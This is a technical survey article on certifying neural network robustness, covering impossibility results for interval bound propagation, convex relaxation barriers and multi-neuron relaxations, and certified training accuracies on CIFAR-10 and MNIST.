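With one input, however, any continuous function that both rises and falls takes some value y at two inputs but nowhere between them, so no ReLU network that computes it has exact IBP bounds on every box. Rewriting the ten-piece arch therefore could not have removed all the looseness that remained on boxes such as [0.4, 0.6]. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that, conversely, every piecewise linear function of one input that never falls, or never rises, has a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds. Ordinary interval arithmetic has a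 similar limit. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* studies polynomials for which interval arithmetic fails to give the exact range, however one rewrites the formula.

### Any fixed fraction of the radius

This is compatible with the interval universal approximation theorem, which says that for any tolerance chosen in advance, there is a network whose IBP bounds are within that tolerance of the target's true range. For example, the target 1 − |x| has a minimum of 1 − ε on [−ε, ε], so a network with tolerance δ can be certified on all three points whenever ε is below 1 − δ. A tolerance of 0.01 covers every radius below 0.99, but a radius of 0.995 needs a smaller tolerance and therefore another network. The three-point result requires a single network to cover every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the margin 1 − ε shrinks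 to zero, so any fixed positive tolerance is eventually too large.

For a fixed fraction of the radius, a small network with two hidden layers is enough. Let

S_c(x) = 1 − R(1 − R((x − c + g)/(2g))).

This is a step that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from c − g to c + g. It nests its ReLUs in the same way as the falling ramp, so IBP is exact for it on every box. Now combine a step up at −1 with a step down at 1:

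n(x) = −1 + 2S₋₁(x) − 2S₁(x).

With g = 0.1, the first step is 1 throughout [−0.9, 0.9] and the second is 0, so IBP returns [1, 1]. On the boxes of radius 0.9 around −2 and 2, it returns [−1, −1]. So four ReLUs are enough to certify all three points at 90% of the full radius.

The proof for the middle point works up to a radius of 1 − g/2, or 0.95 here. Narrower steps bring this radius closer to 1, but they also make the network's steepest slope, 1/g, grow without limit.

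The same holds for any finite dataset with any number of inputs. Let r be half the smallest distance between two points with different labels, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. At any radius smaller than r, boxes around points with different labels don't touch, so some continuous function equals +1 on every box of one class and −1 on every box of the other. Applying the interval theorem to this function with a tolerance of ½ gives a network that IBP certifies on every box. At radius r, two boxes with different labels touch, and no function can equal both +1 and −1 where they meet.

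Some other limits remain even when a tolerance is allowed. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm and the activation function acts on each neuron separately. When such a network approximates the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, its error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) on some input. Always returning ½ gives an error of at most ½, so when d is large, even the best of these networks barely improves on a constant. ReLU networks without the constraint can compute the maximum exactly, and the interval theorem guarantees one with IBP bounds as close as desired.

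The exact result by Hwang and colleagues implies that floating-point networks avoid the three-point limit. The largest single-precision number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. A floating-point program can return a positive output at that number and a negative output just above 1 without passing through 0, so the continuity argument fails.

### The limit for one hidden layer

The step network has two hidden layers. With only one, Mirman and colleagues found a limit that applies well below the full radius. Their dataset has k points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or +1 at each point. For any radius α above 0 and up to 1, IBP cannot certify such a network on

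⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 points for α = ½ and 25 for α = 0.1.

A robust network with one hidden layer always exists. Mirman and colleagues build one by placing a triangular hat of height 1 over each point labeled +1 and an upside-down hat over each point labeled −1. Each hat takes three ReLUs. For evenly spaced points, the hats add up to a zigzag that crosses zero halfway between neighbors, so the network is robust at every radius below 1.

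The certificates fail because the zigzag must turn repeatedly. Between a −1 and the next +1, the output rises by 2 over a distance of 2, so the slope is at least 1 somewhere. After the +1, the slope is at most −1 somewhere, so it falls by at least 2 around each peak. Only neurons with negative output weights can lower the slope as x increases. A right-facing neuron does this by switching on, and a left-facing one by switching off. For the neurons that make one peak, the absolute values of the products of their input and output weights must therefore add up to at least 2.

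These neurons affect the bounds far from the peak, because the right-facing ones stay on to the right end of the data and the left-facing ones to the left end. Suppose P points have the label +1. If we add up the products for all active neurons with negative output weights at the first of these points, and again at the last, the P − 2 peaks in between contribute at least 2(P − 2) to the two sums together. One of the sums is therefore at least P − 2.

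On a box of radius α, IBP lowers its bound by α times that sum, since it lets all these neurons reach their largest outputs at once. The true output at the point is 1, so the lower bound is at most

1 − α(P − 2).

For α = ½, this reaches 0 when P = 4, which requires seven alternating points that start and end with +1. If the data start and end with −1, the same argument works with the signs reversed. Mirman and colleagues get their slightly larger number from an induction that adds two points at a time.

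A second hidden layer prevents the buildup. The network can use one clipped step between each pair of neighboring data points. Every step is constant on the boxes around these points, so IBP returns exactly −1 or +1 for any number of points and any fixed radius below 1.

The condition that outputs equal −1 or +1 also matters more than it may seem. Consider the network

1 − 2R(x) + 8R(x − 2) − 24R(x − 4) + 72R(x − 6) − …,

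in which each weight after the 8 is −3 times the previous one. It has one hidden layer, and its outputs at 0, 2, 4 and 6 are 1, −3, 9 and −27. On [3.75, 4.25], the IBP lower bound is 1 − 8.5 + 14 − 6 = 0.5, so the sign is certified. At radius ¼, the bound nearest to zero is 0.5 or −0.5 at every point, however many points there are. The theorem's limit for this radius is 13 points, but this network isn't covered because its outputs triple from one point to the next, reaching 531,441 at the thirteenth. The abstract of the 2021 paper leaves out the condition on the outputs, so it claims more than the theorem proves.

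### Whether this explains the accuracy gap

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why certified accuracy lagged behind ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 at the time were about 60% and more than 95% respectively. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because people certify images at radii well below the full radius r.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. We write r for half the smallest such distance. The radii below are common in experiments. The MNIST radius comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*.

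| Dataset | r | Radius in use | Share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.047 | 0.031 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.090 | 0.005 | 6% |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. At all these radii, the interval theorem guarantees a network that labels every training image correctly and that IBP can certify on every box. The three-point theorem doesn't rule out such a network, though it might be far too large to build and might do badly on new images. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy that robust networks lose to training methods, and point to the large gap between those networks' training and test results. They tested robustness with attacks, so their experiments don't show whether the same explanation holds for certified networks.

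The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues describes an architecture that avoids the three-point limit. Each neuron computes the max-norm distance from its input to a stored point, and two layers of these neurons can score each class by minus the distance to its nearest training point. At the input 0 in the three-point dataset, the scores are 0 for the label +1 and −2 for the label −1. The lead of 2 gives a Lipschitz certificate for every radius below 1, and the same holds at −2 and 2. Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage over conventional networks certified with IBP. It is fundamental only at the full radius, because conventional networks can also be certified at smaller radii. At those radii, the advantage of the distance network is its size, since it needs only n hidden neurons for n training points.

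Mirman and colleagues report an experiment that counts against their explanation. Their theorems extend to other bounded activation functions that never decrease, but not to the absolute value. If the absolute value is the activation function, a single neuron computes |x|, and IBP is exact for 1 − |x|. Replacing ReLUs with activation functions like this should therefore help if the impossibility theorem is the main cause of the gap. In their preliminary experiments, it made neither training nor certification easier. They take this as a sign that a more general theorem exists, but a cause unrelated to the theorem would explain the result equally well.

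At the radii in use, the three-point theorem does not refute the same researchers' 2019 view that such failures come from the network's size or the optimizer. Training experiments also point towards optimization. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports that training with loose intervals often leads to higher certified robustness than training with tighter relaxations. If the looseness of IBP were the main obstacle, the tighter relaxations should do better. Baader and colleagues (2023) still described the accuracy gap as poorly understood.

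## 2019 to 2026: exact bounds from tighter convex relaxations

The triangle relaxation certifies one small network on the three-point dataset at every radius below 1, which IBP cannot do for any network. The network is 1 − R(x) − R(−x). On the box [−ε, ε], the triangle's upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + ε)/2 and (ε − x)/2, which add up to ε. The certified lower bound is therefore 1 − ε, which is the true minimum. Around −2 and 2 both neurons are stable, so the bounds are exact there too.

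Some limits therefore apply only to IBP. Whether a tighter relaxation removes the other limits depends on how many inputs the function has and how many neurons the verifier handles together.

### The single-neuron barrier

Most fast verifiers enclose each activation function in its own convex region. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle, so no method of this kind can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every such neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this limit also applies to methods that seem to avoid it.

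Dual verifiers are the main example. They drop the equation y = R(v) that ties a neuron's output to its input, and instead add its violation, weighted by a multiplier, to the quantity being minimized. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the network's output, and the verifier searches for the multipliers that give the highest one. Although this method starts from the exact equations, Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the triangle. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron contributes a linear function of v and y to minimize. A linear function has the same minimum on a curve as on the smallest convex region around the curve, which for the ReLU is the triangle.

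They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. For each network, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron to find the tightest input bounds that the triangle allows. They then solved more programs for the differences between the scores. This took over 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter and a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem.

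The table covers one architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, on MNIST. It gives bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network mislabels either unchanged or after some permitted change to the pixels.

| Training | Pixel change | Exact solver: at least | Exact solver: at most | Triangle: at most | Fast dual method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
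| against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on certified bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the solver ran out of time on many images, so we know only that the true robust error lies between the solver's two figures. Even so, the triangle relaxation's bound is too high by at least 17 percentage points in the first row and 27 in the second. Despite all the extra computation, it is only about 10 points lower than the fast method's bound. For the third network, which was trained to have tight bounds, the triangle relaxation is off by less than 3 points.

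A second experiment used ten images from each dataset to estimate the largest pixel change that leaves the label intact. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the triangle relaxation could certify. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These factors overstate the relaxation's looseness if the attack missed a smaller change that alters the label, but the solver's results on MNIST show that much of the gap comes from the relaxation.

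Salman and colleagues list three sources of the loss. The relaxation treats the inputs of neurons in one layer as if they varied independently within their intervals. Loose intervals in early layers make the intervals in later layers looser. Every unstable ReLU also adds its own error, which branch and bound can remove by splitting the neuron.

### Functions of one input

The experiments tested networks that were already trained. Different weights might still make the triangle bounds exact, just as R(1 − R(x)) makes the IBP bounds exact for the falling ramp. ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, and Baader and colleagues asked in their 2023 paper which of these functions have a network whose triangle bounds are exact on every box.

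| Inputs | Method | Monotone and convex | Monotone | Convex | Any piecewise linear function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | IBP | yes | yes | no | no |
| one | linear bounds, lower slope always 0 | yes | yes | yes | open |
| one | linear bounds, lower slope always 1 | yes | yes | yes | open |
| one | triangle relaxation | yes | yes | yes | open |
| one | multi-neuron relaxation of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
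| several | triangle relaxation | no | no | no | no |

"Yes" means that every function in the class has a network with exact bounds, and "no" means that at least one function has none. The results for convex functions also hold for concave ones. Baader and colleagues left open whether the three methods in the middle rows can give exact bounds for some network of every function of one input, including functions that rise and fall repeatedly.

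The function |x| shows how the methods differ. IBP cannot be exact for it, because |x| takes the same value on both sides of 0. Linear bound propagation with a lower slope of 0 is exact for the network R(x) + R(−x). On [−1, 1], the lower lines add up to 0, and the upper lines to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1. To get exact bounds, the network needs neurons whose outputs increase away from the function's minimum. The same method gives a lower bound of −1 for the network −x + 2R(x), which also equals |x|.

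The triangle relaxation returns [0, 1] for both networks. On an interval, the best upper line for a convex function is the chord between its end points. The chords of several convex functions add up to the chord of their sum, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is also exact, because the triangle's lower edge is the ReLU itself. A convex function with ten corners can be written with one ReLU per corner, each facing either way, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these networks. The arch is concave, which is why its triangle bounds were exact in every row of the earlier table.

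The argument fails if a network adds some ReLUs and subtracts others, because the upper bound then mixes the chords of some neurons with the lower edges of others. This happened with the ramp R(x) − R(x − 1), whose triangle bounds on [−1, 4] are [−0.6, 1.6] instead of [0, 1].

### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, which needs only one ReLU:

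max(x, y) = y + R(x − y).

On the unit square, the true range is [0, 1]. For IBP, y lies in [0, 1] and x − y in [−1, 1], so the ReLU's output c lies in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2]. The triangle has the upper line c ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so

y + c ≤ (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). The lower bound is 0, which is correct.

The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so running the network at the lowest and highest corners of a box gives its range there. The triangle relaxation does not use this fact. At (1, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1/2.

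Clipping the output at 1 makes the bound exact on this square. The network 1 − R(1 − max(x, y)), with the maximum written as above, still computes max(x, y) there, and its triangle bounds are [0, 1]. On the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1/2, the clip never takes effect, so the upper bound is 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

Baader and colleagues proved that every other network for the maximum also fails on some box. In any ReLU network that computes max(x, y), each neuron switches on and off along finitely many line segments, so these segments cross the diagonal x = y at only finitely many points. Any other point on the diagonal has a small square around it in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. If the square is small enough, the verifier's interval bounds also prove that the neurons that never switch there are stable.

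Let z = x − y. Every unstable neuron in the first layer now has the form R(wz) for some weight w. A weighted sum of such neurons has a single corner, at z = 0, so it equals γz + αR(z) for some constants γ and α. Replacing the sum with this shorter expression never loosens the triangle bounds. Applying another ReLU to γz + αR(z) again gives a function of z with its only corner at 0, so the same replacement works one layer at a time, until the network is

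b + w₁x + w₂y + αR(x − y).

The resulting network must equal x on one side of the diagonal and y on the other, so it must be y + R(x − y). On a square of side s, the triangle relaxation's upper bound for this network is s/2 too high. The bound for the original network is at least s/2 too high as well, because none of the replacements loosened the bounds.

For every network that computes the maximum, the triangle bounds on some boxes are at least 1.5 times as wide as the true range. Like the IBP impossibility theorem, this result is compatible with the interval theorem, because the excess of s/2 shrinks as the square shrinks.

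### Constraints that link several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the joint behaviour of several neurons in one convex region. On the ramp, for example, the outputs p and q always satisfy 0 ≤ p − q ≤ 1. A region for both neurons can include this constraint, which gives the exact bounds [0, 1]. Two separate triangles cannot include it, because each involves only one of the outputs.

For the maximum on the unit square, the missing constraints link the ReLU's output c to x and y separately:

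c ≥ 0, c ≥ x − y, c ≤ x, c ≤ 1 − y.

The third constraint, c ≤ x, holds because y ≥ 0, and the fourth, c ≤ 1 − y, holds because x ≤ 1. The fourth gives y + c ≤ 1, so the upper bound is exact. The triangle's upper line, c ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, is the average of these two constraints. At (x, y) = (1, 1), they require c ≤ 1 and c ≤ 0, but their average allows c to be as large as 1/2.

The name "multi-neuron" is slightly misleading here because the example has only one unstable neuron. The important feature is that the region includes the values that feed the ReLU, not only their weighted sum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that k-ReLU, the first multi-neuron method, would still return 1.5 here, because it groups only unstable neurons and their weighted sums. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*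 (2020) uses constraints that include the values feeding each ReLU, one ReLU at a time. Its fast algorithm verified more properties than the best possible method within the single-neuron barrier.

A verifier can compute exact bounds for the maximum function on every box, not just the unit square, if it uses the smallest convex region around all the inputs and outputs of the hidden layer. The network's output is a linear function of these values, and a linear function has the same range on a set as on the smallest convex region around it. The same reasoning applies to every network with one hidden layer. One hidden layer is enough to represent any piecewise linear function of one input, which is why the multi-neuron row of the table has a "yes".

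Mao and colleagues extend the example to the maximum of d inputs, which a network can compute by comparing the first two, then comparing the result with the third, and so on. Joint constraints on one ReLU per layer give exact bounds on the whole unit cube. Branch and bound with the triangle relaxation needs 2^(d−1) subproblems to find the exact range, or 1,024 for 11 inputs. Each split leaves the problem of bounding a maximum over one fewer input, which the triangle relaxation still cannot do exactly. A verifier that only had to prove that the output stays below a much higher limit could stop sooner.

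### A point that no input reaches

Experiments cannot show whether multi-neuron relaxations overcome the barrier completely, because any failure might disappear if the verifier grouped more neurons. Mao and colleagues therefore studied the strongest possible version. For each layer, it uses the smallest convex region that contains the inputs and outputs of all the neurons together. Computing this region may take far too much computation for a real network, but no relaxation that works one layer at a time is tighter.

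Even this version is not always exact. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two neurons:

u₁ = R(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = R(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. This is the distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1), measured along the axes.

No input reaches (1, 1). If both neurons are active, their outputs add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, the other output is 0. In both cases the distance to (1, 1) is at least 1, so the network's true minimum is 1.

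But the input (−1, −1) gives (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), so the relaxation of the first layer has to include it. The later layers return 0 there, and their constraints cannot exclude the point because they have to be valid for every value in the first layer's region. The certified lower bound is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because the output is a sum of ReLUs.

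The failure resembles the one behind the IBP impossibility theorem, where a box of hidden values contained a combination that no input produces. A convex region fits much more closely than a box, but it still includes such combinations when the set of values that inputs can produce isn't convex.

### How large the error can be

Mao and colleagues proved that for any region of inputs and any number T, some network has a certified lower bound at least T below its true minimum, even with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. One input is enough. On [−1, 1], let the first layer compute u₁ = R(x + 1) and u₂ = R(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The straight line between the two ends passes through (1, 1/2), which is not on the path. The rest of the network computes

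2T(|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|).

This is at least T everywhere on the path, but it is 0 at (1, 1/2). For T = 1,000, the true minimum is 1,000, but the certified lower bound is at most 0.

The function itself is easy to bound. It is convex, with slope −2T up to 0, a flat piece up to 1/2, and slope 4T after that, so it also equals

T + 2T·R(−x) + 4T·R(x − 1/2).

For this network even IBP finds the correct minimum. The error therefore comes from how the first network computes the function, as it did with the cancelling pair.

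A large T also stretches the network's true range, so a large absolute error is not surprising in itself. A second theorem shows that the certified interval can also be any number of times wider than the true range. Let the first layer compute u₁ = R(x) and u₂ = R(1 − x) on [−1, 1]. Either u₁ = 0 or u₁ + u₂ = 1, so the function

u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

is 0 at every input. The outputs also include (0, 2) and (1, 0), whose midpoint is (1/2, 1), and there the function equals 1/4. Multiply it by 4,000. By the classical universal approximation theorem, some ReLU network is within 1/2 of the result on the whole convex region. When this network follows the first layer, the true outputs all lie between −1/2 and 1/2, but the certified upper bound is at least 999.5. Here the theorem that guarantees accurate networks also guarantees one that is accurate and very hard to bound.

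Networks with other activation functions have the same problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result about absolute errors to every continuous non-polynomial activation function, by approximating constructions like these.

### More layers at once

A verifier could in principle handle several layers together. If one convex region enclosed both layers of ReLUs in the two-input example, it would link the output directly to x₁ and x₂ and exclude the false minimum. The smallest convex region around the behaviour of all L layers of a network gives exact bounds. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

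Mao and colleagues proved that jointly handling a fixed share of the layers below 100% is not enough to give exact bounds for every network. Their proof inserts identity layers, which pass their values on unchanged. Counting each linear step and each round of ReLUs as a layer, the two-input example has five layers. Suppose the verifier may handle 90% of a network's layers jointly. Inserting 55 identity layers between the first two layers and the last three brings the total to 60. ReLUs can serve as identity layers here because u₁ and u₂ are never negative. The verifier can now handle any 54 consecutive layers jointly, but no such group reaches from the first two layers to the last three. Even if it relaxes each part perfectly, the only information that passes between the parts is a convex region of values for (u₁, u₂). That region contains (1, 1), so the certified lower bound is again at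 most 0.

A preprocessor could delete these identity layers, and a trained network is unlikely to contain 55 of them in a row. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how large the errors are on the networks people use. Unlike the argument that fast verifiers cannot be exact unless P = NP, it doesn't depend on any assumption about complexity classes. The 2026 revision of the paper includes computer-checked Lean proofs of all its theorems.

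Mao and colleagues call their result the universal convex barrier. It shows that no convex relaxation is exact for all networks if each of its regions covers only part of the network's depth. The result is narrower than its name suggests, because the relaxation of all L layers at once is convex and exact.

### Clipping to a known range

The same paper also proves that for every ReLU network and every convex input region with flat sides, such as a box, another network computes the same function on that region and has exact bounds there under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation.

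The proof adds a clip to the end of f. If the true range on the region is [l, u], the new network is

l + R(f(x) − l) − R(f(x) − u).

This returns f(x) whenever f(x) is between l and u, which is always true on the region. In the two-input example the true range is [1, 2], so the new network computes 1 + p − q, where p = R(f(x) − 1) and q = R(f(x) − 2). The relaxation still allows f(x) to be 0, but p − q lies between 0 and 1 for every value it allows. Because this constraint is linear, it also holds on the smallest convex region containing all possible pairs (p, q). The certified bounds are therefore [1, 2].

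The proof gives no practical method because the clip needs l and u, the ends of f's range, which the verifier is supposed to find. Guessing a range that is too narrow makes the new network compute a different function, so its bounds may not hold for f, while a range that is too wide may give inexact bounds.

Mao and colleagues present the theorem as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot match. For one region, though, IBP can match it if the two ReLUs are nested:

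l + R(u − l − R(u − f(x))).

This is the same nesting as in the clipped steps, and it keeps the IBP bounds between l and u however loose the bounds on f were. The methods differ only when a single network has to be exact on every box, as in the classification by Baader and colleagues. For the maximum of two inputs, such a network exists with joint constraints but not with triangles. The clipping theorem does not show that one exists for every piecewise linear function of several inputs, because a clip chosen for one box does not guarantee exact bounds on the smaller boxes inside it.

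### Tighter relaxations in 2026

Joint constraints for every neuron take a long time to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons in each network and use ordinary linear bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons using branch and bound's rules for deciding what to split, since those rules are already designed to find neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. They added the method to the verifier Marabou, which then solved 49% more robustness problems for MNIST networks and took 17% less time.

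Other relaxations fit input regions that are not boxes. A limit on the Euclidean distance from an image gives a ball, and in 784 dimensions the corners of a box around that ball are 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. A layer's weights turn and stretch the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which earlier methods enclosed in a box or an upright ellipsoid. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape as a constraint and adjust the linear bounds to fit it. On five image classifiers whose training had not limited their Lipschitz constants, their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

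Their method is a semidefinite relaxation, a type of relaxation that uses products of neurons' values. A ReLU with input v and output c satisfies c ≥ 0, c − v ≥ 0 and c(c − v) = 0. The relaxation replaces every product of two values with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every actual matrix of products is. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) looks for patterns of shared inputs that make a related relaxation exact, but only for networks with one layer of ReLUs.

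For deeper networks, a stronger condition on the matrix, called complete positivity, makes the relaxation exact. The resulting problem is convex and covers all layers at once, but it is NP-hard because even checking whether a matrix meets the condition is NP-hard. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of intermediate strength, which requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite relaxation and matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. To save time, the program uses a search that can stop at a local optimum, which is not a valid bound. A second procedure must then confirm that the solution is the global optimum before the bound counts as proved.

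## 2018 to 2026: accuracy and certification in trained networks

Tighter relaxations improve the bounds on an existing network. Certified training instead runs a fast verifier during training to choose weights for which loose bounds are good enough.

### Training on the certified bounds

Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the network scores the correct label well above the others. With two labels, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct label's score minus the other score. Suppose m is 3 at a training image and its lowest value in the box around that image is 1. Suppose also that an attack finds a point in the box where m is 1.5, and that IBP proves only that m is at least −2 throughout the box.

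| Where m comes from | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the image itself | 3 | 0.05 |
| the attack | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| the true minimum on the box | 1 | 0.31 |
| the IBP lower bound | −2 | 2.13 |

Ideally, training would lower the loss at the true minimum of m, but finding that minimum is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the attack finds, which may not be the worst one. Certified training lowers the loss computed from the IBP bound, and this loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. A lower bound on m above 0 proves that the network is robust on that box.

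Gowal and colleagues made this work with IBP in 2018. They give the correct label the lowest score that the bounds allow and every other label the highest, and combine the resulting loss with the ordinary one:

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst scores).

To keep training stable, κ starts at 1 and the boxes start with radius 0. The boxes then slowly grow while κ falls to ½. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a tighter method by Wong and colleagues.

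Researchers usually report two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image), Gowal and colleagues reached a standard accuracy of 49.49% and a certified accuracy of 32.04%, up from the previous best of 21.78%.

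### Combining attacks with interval bounds

A network with 49% standard accuracy is not very useful, so later methods weaken the certified part of the loss. SABR, from 2023, first runs an attack and then computes IBP bounds only on a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

With α = 0.01, the loss in the example above is 0.22, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.31. A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the worst-case loss is low. The certificates come from running a complete verifier on the full boxes after training.

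Two methods from 2026 train a network, the student, to imitate a teacher, which has the same architecture and has already been trained adversarially. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the student to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, while an IBP term keeps the bounds tight. CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student to match the output of the teacher's last hidden layer instead.

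The weight α on the IBP term has to be small but not too small. Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### The best accuracies at two radii

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) suspected that poor tuning had distorted earlier comparisons. They retuned four methods with an automated search, using 300 training runs for each method and radius. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each pair comes from a separate network trained for that radius.

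| Method | Source | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | 70.16% / 50.02% | 49.49% / 32.04% |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
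| CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

Figures for the two radii are not comparable. The larger box contains the smaller one, so a certificate at 8/255 also holds at 2/255, but not the reverse. Hwang and colleagues write that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while provably robust ones reach less than 63%, but they do not give a radius. Several methods have now passed 63% at 2/255, but none is close at 8/255.

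AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255. Another SABR network from the retuning has the highest standard accuracy in this group, 81.96%, and a certified accuracy of 64.11%. SortNet, which uses 1-Lipschitz layers instead of ReLUs, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their training runs with other random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by only 0.54 points at the smaller radius. They also tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. Tuning on held-out training images instead gave worse results in almost every case, so the published figures probably overstate performance on new images.

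The retuning also changes how much newer methods appear to have improved on IBP. At a radius of 2/255, the newest methods certify about 9 points more than well-tuned IBP. At 8/255, the best ReLU network leads it by only half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

### How certified training changes the bounds

Ordinary and adversarial training leave the bounds extremely loose, as the tightness of 0.001 on an adversarially trained classifier showed. A complete verifier does little better on such networks in practice. The CC-Dist teacher for radius 2/255 resisted attacks on 73.26% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 with up to 600 seconds per image.

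Networks with the same accuracy can also vary widely in certified robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports this for ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Training stopped once each network reached 99.4% test accuracy, and a verifier then checked all ten on the same 100 images.

After IBP training, IBP bounds can be almost as good as those from a slow verifier. The table compares the certified accuracy that fast and slow verifiers reach on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The first two rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who use IBP as the fast verifier and a mixed-integer solver as the slow one. The other two are published results that Kaulen and colleagues cite, with linear bounds as the fast method and branch and bound as the slow one.

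| Training | Radius | Fast verifier | Slow verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% |

The slow verifier adds less than a point of certified accuracy at 8/255, but it adds 12 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the method puts so little weight on the IBP loss that the bounds stay fairly loose. MTL-IBP's higher standard accuracy at 2/255 therefore comes with more work for the verifier.

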